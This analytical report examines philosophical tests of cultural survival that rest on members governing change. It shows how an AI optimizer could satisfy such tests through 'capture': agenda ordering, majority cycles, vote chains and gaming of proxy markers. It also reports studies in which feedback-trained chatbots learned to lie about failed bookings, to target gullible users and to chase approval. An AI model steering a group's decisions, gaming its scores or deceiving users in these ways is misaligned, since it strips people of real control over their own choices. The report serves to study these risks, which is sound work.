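# Capture of a culture's own deliberation over how it changes

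## Defining a culture's survival by who governs its changes

Philosophers who defend the rights of cultural minorities need a way to tell whether a culture has changed or disappeared. Several of them look at who governs a change rather than what the change consists of. On this view, a culture goes on in a new form if its own members bring the change about, but may be gone if outsiders impose it. This report uses the term *self-determination criterion* for any rule on which a culture persists through a change if its members governed that change.

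Part of the appeal of a self-determination criterion is that it requires so little of a culture to stay fixed. A guardian who applied it would not have to decide which songs, beliefs or schools matter, only to leave those decisions to the culture's members. But a guardian could still control what they decide through *capture*, which means steering a group's decision process toward an outcome that someone else has chosen while the members go on running the process. Whether a captured process could satisfy the criterion depends on how the criterion defines the members' part in the process.

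An invented case helps distinguish the definitions. A people with its own ancestral language must decide which language its schools will use. They can keep teaching in the ancestral language (Keep), teach in two languages (Bilingual), or switch to the language of the surrounding majority (Switch). Few onlookers would doubt that the culture survives Keep, but it is much less clear whether it could survive Switch, and under what conditions.

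### Why a list of essential traits fails

The simplest test of a culture's survival would be to list the beliefs, values and practices that make it what it is and check later whether people still have them, but such a list is hard to draw up. Critics call this approach essentialism. As the political theorist Alan Patten (2011) explains in *Rethinking Culture*, an essential trait would have to belong to all the members of a culture and to nobody else. In a group of any size, hardly any significant belief or value does, because members disagree with one another and share a good deal with their neighbours. In the invented case, some families will already speak the majority language at dinner, and a few outsiders will have learned the ancestral one.

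If a culture consists of a particular set of beliefs, it ends whenever its members revise that set, so no culture could change its beliefs and survive.

Patten considers two repairs. One comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who held that culture consists of publicly established meanings, not private beliefs. A wink, for example, has a meaning in a given place regardless of what the winker intends. But people contest public meanings too. If every disagreement over meaning marks a border between cultures, the borders will not come close to matching the groups that people usually call cultures. If a single culture can contain rival meanings, then meanings can't be used to distinguish cultures, and it is again unclear when a culture has ended. The other repair is to lengthen the list of traits and require members to have some minimum number of them. But a high minimum would exclude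 many members, and a low one would include outsiders.

Enforcing such a list also does harm. Members who never held the listed beliefs come under pressure to conform, and if the list includes illiberal values, the culture must either keep them or cease to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Culture* adds that a culture's members disagree about which practices define it, so whoever draws up the list takes a side in that disagreement.

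Some critics conclude that nobody can sensibly talk of preserving a culture. Patten thinks giving up the idea would lose too much, because without a way to distinguish change from disappearance, nobody could judge how a policy of protecting minority cultures had turned out, and there might be no reason to begin one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "preservation" can mean keeping a group in existence as a distinct cultural entity, or keeping certain practices that people consider central at a given time. A self-determination criterion is meant to define the group's survival without referring to its practices.

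### Change that members choose

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka made such a definition possible in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) by distinguishing a culture's *character*, meaning its norms, values and institutions at a given time, from its *structure*, meaning the cultural community itself. The character can change a great deal while the structure survives. Kymlicka's example was Quebec's Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, when the Catholic Church lost much of its authority and the province's schools, politics and religious life changed quickly and permanently. Kymlicka judged that the same cultural community existed before and after these changes.

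The example is persuasive, but Kymlicka said little about how to recognise a structure while its character is changing, and conceded that cultural communities are difficult to define. He was more helpful in the later *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), where he wrote that it is "right and proper" for a culture's character to change through its members' choices, and contrasted this with cases in which outsiders' choices endanger the culture's survival. Kymlicka did not offer this contrast as a definition, but Patten turns it into one. On Patten's definition, a culture continues in changed form when its members choose to replace a belief or practice with another, and ceases to exist when outside conditions force the replacement.

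This definition, the choice test, ties a culture's survival to something liberals already value, and it is easy to apply to the schools. If the members choose Switch, their culture has changed but survived, whereas if a ministry in the capital orders it, their culture has ended or at least begun to end.

Even the Quiet Revolution does not fit the choice test neatly. In *Liberalism and the Problem of Cultural Membership*, Lenihan (1991) points out that before 1960 French speakers across Canada could plausibly count as one community, held together by language and religion and led by the Church. Quebec's provincial government then took over that leadership. Citizenship in Quebec became almost a condition of belonging to the nation, and French speakers elsewhere fell back on separate identities, such as Franco-Ontarian or Franco-Manitoban. Lenihan leaves open how far French speakers today belong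 to the same cultural community as the French Canadians of before 1960. This is a difficulty for the choice test because the test depends on who counts as a member, and French speakers in Ontario belonged to the community that the Quiet Revolution transformed but had no vote in Quebec.

The philosopher Eamonn Callan (2016), in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, compares Quebec with China during the Cultural Revolution. In China too, the same community existed before and after the upheaval, but institutions of every kind broke down, while Quebec's were flexible enough to handle rapid change peacefully. Callan concludes that a continuous population is not enough, because people have a setting in which to choose only if some substantial cultural content lasts, in the form of working public and private institutions. This is another problem for defining survival by choice alone, since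 members can choose how their culture changes only if part of it lasts.

### Change under members' control

Patten's own objection to the choice test is simpler: people's choices sometimes end their own culture. The example comes from a 2002 essay by John Terborgh. Misael belongs to the Machiguenga, a people of a remote part of the Peruvian Amazon, and his skill with the bow and arrow is legendary. He has moved his family to Boca Manu, a river port with a mixed population, where there is little demand for an archer and he takes what menial work he can get. He moved because the missionary school in his village is poor and the school in town offers his children a better life. They will grow up speaking Spanish, and if enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear in a generation or two.

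According to Terborgh, neither poverty nor oppression drove the family out. For readers who still doubt that the choice was free, Patten suggests replacing Misael with a member of a reasonably prosperous minority who moves in search of something even better. By the choice test, Machiguenga culture is continuing in a new form, but Terborgh and Patten both think it is being lost.

The choice test fails even if only collective decisions count, because a people could decide together to hand its children's upbringing to somebody else. A defender of the test could propose this restriction on the grounds that Misael chose a school for his children, but no Machiguenga, alone or together, chose the end of the culture. That argument has some merit, and it is one reason to look at group procedures as well as individual moves.

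Terborgh argued that archery, the language and a Machiguenga way of thinking are being lost in Boca Manu. Yu and Shepard objected that this treats a culture as static, when the Machiguenga had been remaking theirs all along through dealings with the Incas, the Spanish, the Peruvian state, Protestant missionaries, and rubber and oil companies. (If their culture survived all those changes, members' free choice seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a culture's survival.) Patten agrees with Terborgh that the culture is being lost, but for a different reason. In Patten's account, a culture is lost when something disrupts the processes by which existing members pass it on.

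Under this definition, a culture survives as long as its existing members control the socialization of newcomers, above all of the next generation. Socialization here includes the family, schools, workplaces, government, the media and language itself. The newcomers' culture then counts as a continuation of the existing one, however different it turns out to be. That continuity ends if existing members lose control, whether they gave it up or someone took it from them.

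Patten says the members of a group control an institution if they "occupy most of the key positions of power and responsibility" in it, if most of the other participants are incipient members, or both. Incipient members are people who have already had some socialization into the group elsewhere, such as at home. So members control a school when they make up the majority of its teachers and key decision-makers, or when a significant number of the pupils have at least one parent in the group.

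The "and/or" is too loose. Read literally, it would make the pupils' background sufficient, so a boarding school in which a hostile state's officials taught only a minority's children would count as under that minority's control. Patten cannot mean this, because he describes placing such children in state residential schools as a blatant and brutal effort to extinguish a culture. Control has to depend mainly on who holds the key positions, since the pupils' background is better evidence of whose school it is than of who runs it.

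With that proviso, the account handles both main cases. Francophone Quebecers had raised most of the generation that made the Quiet Revolution, and that generation raised the next, so the culture continued through a dramatic change in its values. Misael's children will have teachers, classmates and eventually bosses who are mostly not Machiguenga, so the Machiguenga will have had only a small part in forming them.

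Patten's general theory of culture, the *social lineage account*, builds on this. People share a culture to the extent that they have undergone a common set of formative conditions, distinct from those that formed others. Patten models this on how many biologists think of a species, as a lineage that breeds apart from others rather than as a set of traits. Lineages can branch, so Patten treats continuity as a weaker relation than identity. The French and French-Canadian cultures of 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, although the two were plainly different by then. This offers an answer to Lenihan, because the Québécois and the Franco-Ontarians may likewise each continue the older French-Canadian culture without being identical to it.

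For the invented people, the language used in the classroom would then do little by itself to determine whether their culture continues. If they adopt Switch and their own teachers and officials keep running the schools, their culture continues in another language. This carries some risk, because Patten counts language and media among the formative influences, and every child would now be able to follow the majority's media. If Switch instead means sending the children to the majority's schools, transmission is breaking down, even if the people voted for it unanimously.

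Even when a culture's members control how it changes, not all of them necessarily share that control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Anne Phillips worries that the people who control socialization may not represent the other members, and may use their position to enforce norms that would not win wide agreement without coercion. A council of elders that staffs every school and tolerates no dissent would easily pass Patten's test.

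### Change that members argue over

Other theorists therefore look at how members deal with one another. Alasdair MacIntyre gave an influential version of this approach in *After Virtue* (1981), though he wrote about traditions rather than cultures. Traditions mattered to him because there is "no way to possess the virtues except as part of a tradition", a sentence quoted at the head of the chapter *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*. In his view, a living tradition is an argument that runs across generations, partly about which goods the tradition exists to pursue. For example, the members of a university that carries a tradition will keep disagreeing about what a university is and ought to be.

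Disagreement is thus a sign of health, so the internal variation that is a problem for the essentialist becomes an advantage here. MacIntyre thought that a tradition was dying or already dead if its adherents set it against reasoning and conflict. Applied to the schools, this view gives a result that neither choice nor control would give. Switch could continue a long argument about what the people owe to their ancestors and to their children, while Keep could end the tradition if the elders imposed it and forbade discussion.

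Seyla Benhabib makes a similar point about cultures, which, in a phrase that Patten quotes, "are constituted through contested practices". In her view, outside observers create much of a culture's apparent unity, while insiders share stories whose meaning they dispute. The philosopher James Tully likewise describes cultures as continuously negotiated, among their members and with others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on such a view the forums in which members negotiate, share and pass on their culture need protection. These forums should be robust, inclusive and free of unwanted outside interference.

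Benhabib, in *The Claims of Culture* (2002), also limits what groups may do in the name of culture. She considers legal pluralism and power-sharing among groups compatible with deliberative democracy as long as they respect egalitarian reciprocity, voluntary self-ascription (people say for themselves which group they belong to) and the freedom to leave and to associate. Johannes Niemand's doctoral thesis, *The autonomy of culture* (2013), comes closer to a test. Niemand models a culture's autonomy on a person's and requires that the dominant account of the culture arise by consensus and not by the exertion of power. An institutional way out for dissenters shows that this requirement is met.

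Benhabib's view makes it harder to say what would count as the end of a culture, because she doubts that cultures are "meaningfully discrete wholes". The nearest equivalent would be the closing of the forums where members dispute what their practices mean, either because some members can no longer take part or because outsiders have taken over the dispute. On that reading, a people might keep its language, its schools and all its offices and still have lost what Benhabib thought worth protecting.

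### The common schema

These accounts differ in purpose and vocabulary, but a single form of words covers them:

> Culture C persists through a change if the members of C governed that change by process D.

No one in this literature defines a culture's survival quite so bluntly by who governs its changes. Patten's account fits this definition least well, because it concerns who runs institutions over time, not who made a particular decision. It does fit if members count as governing a change when they still control the institutions through which they pass on the changed culture.

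"Governed" can then mean that the members *chose* the change, that they *controlled* the institutions that carried it out, or that they *deliberated* over it on acceptable terms. One can hold without the others. If the people debate the schools openly for a year and vote for Switch, and the majority's education ministry then supplies the teachers and head teachers, the members have deliberated and chosen but no longer control the schools. If a few families who hold every senior post introduce Bilingual by decree, members control the schools but there was no deliberation, and whether "the members" chose Bilingual depends on whether a few families can choose for everybody. Parents may also move their children one by one to majority-language schools in town, without any meeting. Each parent then chose, as Misael did, but the people as a body neither controlled nor deliberated over anything.

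Callan argues that a people's self-determination and the preservation of its culture are different things, an objection that applies to the whole schema. A people may want to govern itself for reasons that have little to do with culture, and may then do little to preserve the culture it has. Callan's example is Ireland, which became far more like England culturally in the decades after independence than it had been in centuries of British rule. Most Irish people view this with indifference or approval. Callan would not think the case for greater self-rule for one of Canada's First Nations much weaker if it would probably leave that nation's culture less distinctive. In Joëlle Michaud-Ouellet's thesis, *Self-Determining Peoples Against the Myth of the Civic Nation* (2009), however, being self-determining means that members can secure their culture's survival and flourishing.

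This dispute is partly about words. In Kymlicka's terms, Ireland changed its character and kept its structure, and Callan would hardly deny that Ireland still exists as a community. But Callan is right that a good account of who should decide on a change is not necessarily a good measure of what survives it. Anyone who adopts the schema must call the culture preserved after any change, provided that its members governed the change in the required way. That may be the right attitude for a neighbouring state with no business interfering, but it is a much stranger one for someone whose job is to keep the culture alive.

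These philosophers were contributing to debates among people, not writing instructions for a machine. Kymlicka (2016) describes the early work as an attempt to show that liberals are not atomists and that individual autonomy relies on a cultural context of choice. Patten was answering critics who held that multiculturalism requires essentialism, and he allows that what counts as a culture depends partly on which questions inquirers find important. People who use criteria in such debates can examine an odd case and reject the verdict, as Patten did when the choice test gave the wrong answer about Misael.

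An *optimizer* is an agent that searches effectively for the actions that score highest on its objective. If that objective is a self-determination criterion, the optimizer has no reason of its own to reject an odd verdict that scores well. *Perverse satisfaction* is meeting the letter of a criterion in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose an optimizer must preserve the invented people's culture, with the schema as its definition of success, and finds that Switch would be the easiest of the three outcomes to serve. It is not allowed to impose Switch, because the members have to govern the change themselves, but the schema does not limit what it may do to the process by which they arrive at Switch.

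## How the criterion can be met while someone else picks the outcome

Suppose the invented people settles the school question in an assembly of 90 delegates, all of them members, split into three camps of 30. The elders rank Keep first, Bilingual second and Switch last. The parents rank Bilingual first, Switch second and Keep last, because above all they want their children to speak the majority language. The youngest delegates rank Switch first, Keep second and Bilingual last, because they think a school that taught in two languages would teach neither well. The optimizer acts as the assembly's secretariat. It drafts motions, answers delegates' questions and arranges meetings, and afterwards it produces teaching materials for whichever policy wins.

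The decision then has a simple general form:

> outcome = D(preferences; agenda, information, forum)

D is the procedure by which the members decide, and their *preferences* are their rankings of the options. The *agenda* is the set of options before the group, their grouping and order, and what happens if the group chooses nothing. *Information* covers the facts, arguments and signals that reach the members. The *forum* is the body that deliberates, including its membership, subdivisions, chair and voting rule. Members bring their preferences with them, but somebody has to arrange the other three inputs before a vote can take place. (The division is not perfectly clean, since the youngest delegates might rank Bilingual higher if they read about a bilingual school that worked.)

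If the motion offers only Switch or Keep, Switch wins by 60 votes to 30. If it offers Switch or Bilingual, Bilingual wins by the same margin, and if it offers Bilingual or Keep, Keep wins by that margin too. No delegate has changed their mind between these votes, yet whoever writes the motion can produce any of the three outcomes.

### Who ran the process and who set it up

To apply the schema, an observer asks whether the members governed the change by D. Here they plainly did, since the delegates are members, they vote under their own rule, and their own officials carry out the result. But the schema restricts only who runs D, not who sets the agenda, the information or the forum. If some choice of those inputs would lead the delegates, with their actual preferences, to vote for Switch, an optimizer that controls the inputs can get Switch while still meeting the criterion.

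Patten's test gives the same result. Patten counts members as controlling an institution when they hold most of its key positions, and after a steered vote for Switch, the same members are still the head teachers, teachers and officials.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Patten's test covers the ability to achieve goals fairly well, because people who run the schools can usually carry out a language policy, but it barely covers the ability to set them. Checking who held the posts was enough in the residential schools that Patten condemns, because the state both staffed the classrooms and decided what they were for. An optimizer, however, can leave a culture's members in every post while it decides which policy they will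 carry out.

The deliberative accounts are harder to satisfy in this way because they already require forums free of unwanted interference, or consensus reached without the exertion of power. But the delegates may welcome a secretariat that writes clear motions, in which case its interference is not unwanted, and a two-option ballot does not look like an exertion of power. Whether these accounts rule out a steered vote depends on the definition of "interference".

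### Why an optimizer would steer

A self-determination criterion gives an optimizer no reason to prefer one outcome to another. If the members govern the decision, their culture counts as preserved whether the outcome is Keep, Bilingual or Switch. Anything else in the optimizer's objective, however minor, can then determine which outcome it favors.

Cost is the obvious candidate. Say that supporting the schools would cost the optimizer 10 million a year under Keep, 12 million under Bilingual and 2 million under Switch, because textbooks, software and trained teachers already exist in the majority language. If the assembly would otherwise have chosen Bilingual, steering it to Switch saves 10 million every year. In general, moving the outcome from *x* to *y* pays whenever

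> c(x) − c(y) > s,

where *c* is the cost of supporting an outcome and *s* is the cost of steering, including the risk that someone finds out and declares the criterion unmet. When the steering consists of drafting one motion instead of another, *s* may be tiny.

A designer might try to prevent this by making preservation a thousand times more important than money, but the choice would still depend on money because preservation scores the same either way.

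Other goals can have the same effect. An optimizer that also gives health advice or helps people find work would probably do that job better if everyone used the majority language. Its training data may favour that language too. Schmer-Galunder (2026) observes in *Culture in the Code* that English dominates AI training data. A system trained on such data will often be weakest in a language with few speakers. An optimizer with no costs and no other goals would have no reason to steer the outcome, but it is hard to think of a real system like that.

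### Capture, coercion and advice

Capture differs from coercion, in which the optimizer might threaten to close the clinic unless the assembly votes for Switch. The delegates would still cast the votes, but the choice test would catch this, because an outside threat forced the change. It also differs from removing members from office. If the optimizer filled the head teachers' posts with outsiders, Patten's test would register the loss at once. (Replacing stubborn elders with other members who happen to favour Switch is a different matter. It leaves members in every post and steers the result through the forum, so it belongs with capture.)

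Advice is much harder to distinguish from capture, because any adviser has to select what to say. A secretariat that refused to tell delegates what Bilingual would cost would be serving them badly. An honest adviser selects what is true and relevant to the members' question, and would report the facts just as readily if they favoured Keep, whereas an agent engaged in capture selects what to say for its effect on the vote. In principle, one could test for this by making Keep the easiest policy for the optimizer to serve, leaving everything about the schools and the children as it was, and seeing whether the briefing changes. If it does, the optimizer's interests were shaping what the members heard. Delegates cannot easily run that test, though an auditor with access to the system might be able to.

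One might hope to detect capture by its effects on individual members. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for people who talk to AI assistants. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't match their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a local forest. An assistant might persuade this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, press them to rank economic needs above it, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. Deferring to an adviser does not count as disempowerment unless it has one of these effects.

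This is a sensible standard for advice, and it would catch some forms of capture through information. It would miss the two-option ballot, because the steering there happens in the process and doesn't distort any individual's beliefs or values. Each delegate choosing between Switch and Keep may have accurate beliefs and sincere values, and may cast the vote that expresses them.

### Scoring a culture by signs of control

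An optimizer cannot directly observe whether "the members governed the change", so somebody has to define it in terms of things that can be measured. This creates a second way to meet the criterion without self-government, which is to satisfy the measures alone.

A well-documented set of such measures comes from research on suicide. In 1998 the psychologists Chandler and Lalonde compared 196 Indigenous communities, or bands, in British Columbia in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*. They held that people look after their own future because they see themselves as continuing into it, and that young people find it harder to see themselves this way when their culture is in disarray. They therefore expected fewer youth suicides in communities that were working to restore their culture.

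From 1987 to 1992, the provincial coroner recorded 108.4 suicides a year per 100,000 First Nations people aged 15 to 24, compared with 24.0 among everyone that age in the province. But in 111 of the 196 communities, no young person died by suicide during the five-year study period, while some of the others had rates hundreds of times the national average.

Chandler and Lalonde then looked for signs of cultural continuity. No purpose-built measure existed, so they put together six markers from what government agencies happened to record and compared youth suicide rates in communities with and without each one.

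| Marker | What counted | Rate with marker | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | A legal right to a large measure of economic and political independence | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Education | Most pupils attended a band-run school | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Land claims | Early steps to secure title to traditional lands | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Health services | Some direct control, such as funding for permanent staff | 89.0 | 125.1 |
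| Police and fire services | Substantial local control, judged for fire services largely by who owned the equipment | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| Cultural facilities | At least one facility for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |

*Suicides a year per 100,000 First Nations people aged 15 to 24.*

The rate was also lower in communities with more of the markers, falling from 137.5 in those with none to zero in those with all six. Ten years later, *Cultural Continuity as a Protective Factor against Suicide in First Nations Youth* (Chandler and Lalonde, 2008) reported the same pattern in data for 1993 to 2000 and added two markers.

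The association is striking and held up in a second period, but it rests on small numbers. Only 2,201 young people lived in self-governing communities, so a rate of 18.2 means about two deaths in five years, compared with about twelve at the average rate for First Nations youth. The gap is large, but two or three more deaths would have narrowed it considerably. The education figures are also somewhat inconsistent. Chandler and Lalonde attribute 11.3% of the suicides to communities with 21.8% of the young people, which implies a rate of about 56, not 71.1. More importantly, they concede that the relation may not be causal and that a third factor could explain both the markers and the suicides. Capable leaders and little internal conflict, for example, might help a community both win its land claim and keep its young people safe.

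A marker used in research only has to correlate with the thing it stands for, but one used as an optimizer's score has to keep correlating with it while an agent works hard to raise the score. These markers almost certainly would not. An agent scored on them could buy a fire engine, build a cultural centre, fund a nurse's post, file the land claim, enrol the pupils in a band-run school and negotiate a self-government agreement. The community would then score six out of six even if its members had decided nothing. Chandler and Lalonde chose the markers as evidence that communities had wrested their affairs back from government agencies, and a donated fire engine is not evidence of that.

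The education marker has another weakness in the case of the invented people. It records who runs the school, not what language the children speak there, so Switch and Keep would score the same.

The harm may also take a long time to appear. Schmer-Galunder retells the political scientist James Scott's account of German scientific forestry, which began in the eighteenth century. Foresters planted timber trees in straight lines and cleared the undergrowth, and timber production and revenue rose. It took several generations for the soil to degrade and the forests to become more vulnerable to storms and disease. Likewise, if an optimizer had supplied a people's institutions, the people could look healthy by every marker for years after they had stopped using those institutions to decide anything.

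### Systems that learn to influence their scorers

An optimizer can end up steering without having reasoned that steering is useful, although the argument so far has treated it as if it had. Developers often train AI systems on people's responses, rewarding whatever gets approval, and a system that can change those responses may learn to do so.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small chatbots, which already had safety training, to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, it learned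 to talk users out of travelling.

In another setting, 2% of the users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice only to them, while standard tests for flattery and toxicity found almost nothing wrong. An optimizer trying to sway an assembly likewise does not have to win everyone over. If a vote stands at 60 to 30, switching 16 delegates from the majority to the minority would reverse the result.

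The users in those experiments were language models, but later work involved real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that Meta trained partly on the heart emojis users can attach to its messages. In a live trial, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, over-optimized versions repeatedly signed off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is fairly harmless, but it is a clear case of a system raising its score by changing the scorers' behaviour rather than by serving them better.

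Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality was the most common severe problem, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly also sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. The researchers measured potential because they could rarely see what users did next, and they acknowledge that some people may simply like to defer.

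None of these studies involved a group making a decision together, and seeking hearts is very different from swaying an assembly. But they do support one premise of the argument, that a system can influence people without anyone instructing it to. It only needs a reward that depends on what those people do and some means of affecting what they do. The assembly's secretariat meets both conditions, because its costs depend on how the delegates vote.

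### Capture that nobody intended

Members can also lose control of a process when no agent, human or artificial, prefers any particular outcome. This falls outside the definition of capture because nobody chose the result. The structure is otherwise the same, in that the members run D but something other than their preferences determines what D produces.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people act on them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because these systems could not run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, even without a sudden takeover or coordinated bid for power.

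Until now, songs, beliefs and practices have needed human hosts to spread, which has somewhat limited how much they could harm those hosts. Once AI systems also create, spread and select them, whatever these systems can easily understand and transmit has an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever, with more elaborate art and stronger ties between peoples, but have little influence within the states that surround them.

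By this argument, Switch could happen slowly in the schools. The tools work best in the majority language, so the best exercises, the quickest answers and the funniest stories are all in that language. Children gradually turn to them, and parents adjust. No one tampers with the ballot when the assembly votes for Switch, but the vote only ratifies what has already happened.

This argument is theoretical, and its larger claims depend on how AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, explicitly or not, that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. The school case requires much less progress, since tools that already exist could reduce the use of a language with few speakers.

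*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of one way a group can go wrong with no one steering it. Suppose the delegates want to know how many years a child needs to learn to read well in two languages. Each has some evidence of their own and consults the same AI system, which learns from all of them and reports their pooled beliefs. The delegates treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions. They therefore count those opinions twice, the system learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

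Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives to each person's belief, λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the system's, and N − 1 the number of people. The group converges on the truth if

> (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1.

Above that threshold it almost surely does not, and in numerical simulations it became confident of a false answer. For 90 delegates and equal weights, the threshold is about 0.105, so this failure begins when each side counts the other's stated confidence at slightly more than a tenth of its full value. The model omits things that would help a real assembly, such as delegates talking to one another or checking the facts themselves. People may also trust a pooled opinion less as the pool grows.

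The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a large collection of ChatGPT conversations and measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could examine, as expected under the hypothesis. When they followed heavy users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. They present this as early evidence and say they do not yet know why the drops occurred.

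Even a system meant only to find out what members think could feed such a loop. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that the tools researchers use to describe a culture are increasingly the same ones that act within it. A secretariat that surveyed the delegates by chatting with them would also be informing them.

Chin and colleagues describe a similar drift in organisations that let AI systems formulate their objectives. The stated objectives can move away from the organisation's values "without any single decision being clearly wrong". They understand humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals, and they think people could lose it by delegating one local decision after another, often rationally. They advise organisations to let AI set lower-level goals, which people can check, but to use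 it only for analysis when higher-level goals are at stake. On this advice, the assembly might let the optimizer plan the school timetable but not propose the options for the language of instruction.

That would be a sensible precaution, and it would do more than a rule against *trying* to bring about Switch. An optimizer could obey such a rule, yet the tools it supplies and the answers it repeats could still leave the delegates with only one policy that seemed worth voting for.

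## Setting the agenda

A ballot that offers only Switch or Keep invites the obvious complaint that Bilingual is missing. Suppose a delegate makes that complaint and the secretariat agrees to put all three options before the assembly. The delegates will vote between two of them, then between the winner and the third, but the secretariat still decides which two go first.

### Choosing the order and the groups

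The delegates' preferences form a *majority cycle*, in which Keep beats Bilingual, Bilingual beats Switch and Switch beats Keep. Every delegate has a consistent ranking, but the assembly as a whole has none. Whichever option enters last meets an opponent that it can beat:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or Bilingual | Keep | Keep or Switch | Switch |
| Switch or Keep | Switch | Switch or Bilingual | Bilingual |
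| Bilingual or Switch | Bilingual | Bilingual or Keep | Keep |

A secretariat that wants Switch therefore holds it back for the second vote. It could give the respectable reason that delegates should settle what they want for their own language before considering anyone else's.

Grouping the options works just as well, and the secretariat can get any of the three outcomes by choosing which fair question to open with. Each delegate votes for the group that contains their favourite. If the question is "Should our schools teach in one language or two?", the elders and the youngest delegates both want one, so "one" wins by 60 to 30. The assembly then has to decide which language, and Switch beats Keep, although the opening question did not mention switching. If the opening question is whether children should go on learning in the ancestral language, the elders and parents outvote the youngest,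 and Keep then beats Bilingual. If it is whether the schools should use the majority language at all, the parents and the youngest outvote the elders, and Bilingual then beats Switch.

### Chains of majority votes

With three options, the secretariat can only deliver something that a third of the delegates like best. It has more room when the options are quantities. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied majority votes on policies with two or more dimensions. Each voter in the model has an ideal policy, prefers any policy closer to that ideal, and votes accordingly whenever two policies meet. McKelvey proved that if no policy can survive a majority vote against all the others, then for any starting policy *x* and any target *y* there is a chain

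> x = a₀, a₁, a₂, …, aₖ = y

in which a majority prefers each policy to the one before it. The "if" excludes very little, because an unbeatable policy exists only when the voters' ideals happen to lie in a rare, balanced pattern around it.

Suppose the assembly must also decide how many lessons a week the schools give to the people's own history and crafts, and what share of the community's budget the schools receive. The elders want 25 lessons and 20% of the budget, the parents 15 lessons and 30%, and the youngest delegates 5 lessons and 20%. Everyone cares as much about one lesson as about one percentage point. The present policy of 15 lessons and 24% is a reasonable compromise. The secretariat proposes three changes in turn.

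| Policy | Distance from elders' ideal | From parents' ideal | From youngest delegates' ideal | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 lessons, 24% | 10.8 | 6.0 | 10.8 | (present policy) |
| 15 lessons, 17% | 10.4 | 13.0 | 10.4 | Elders and youngest |
| 3 lessons, 30% | 24.2 | 12.0 | 10.2 | Parents and youngest |
| 15 lessons, 41% | 23.3 | 11.0 | 23.3 | Elders and parents |

Each change passes by 60 votes to 30. At the end, the number of lessons is the same as at the start, the schools take 41% of the budget, and all 90 delegates prefer the original policy to the result.

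This result does not depend on measuring preferences by distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that agendas can reach almost any policy, including ones that everybody likes less than some alternative, as long as voters' preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. (In the example, each camp acts as a single voter.) Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain that a single agent who controls the agenda can therefore almost always design one that yields whatever outcome the agent wants.

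The trick would be harder in practice than it sounds. The secretariat would have to know the delegates' preferences quite precisely, and nobody could be allowed to object when it proposed cutting crafts to three lessons a week. It would also have to close the agenda at the right moment, since a motion to go back to 15 lessons and 24% would pass by 90 votes to none. An optimizer that had talked to every delegate might well know enough, but it would still need the power to refuse that motion.

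An assembly can also protect itself by deciding one quantity at a time. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers this arrangement. In a vote on lessons alone, nothing beats 15, because as many delegates want more as want fewer. In a vote on the budget alone, nothing beats 20%. The assembly ends up with 15 lessons and 20% whichever question comes first. But somebody has to decide what counts as a separate question. Legislatures often do so by dividing the work among committees, which is a way of steering through the forum.

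### Agendas in real committees

A theorem about chains of votes leaves open whether anyone could steer a real group. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), by Charles Plott and Michael Levine, describes the best-known attempt, which took place in a flying club to which both belonged. The club was about to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Early discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

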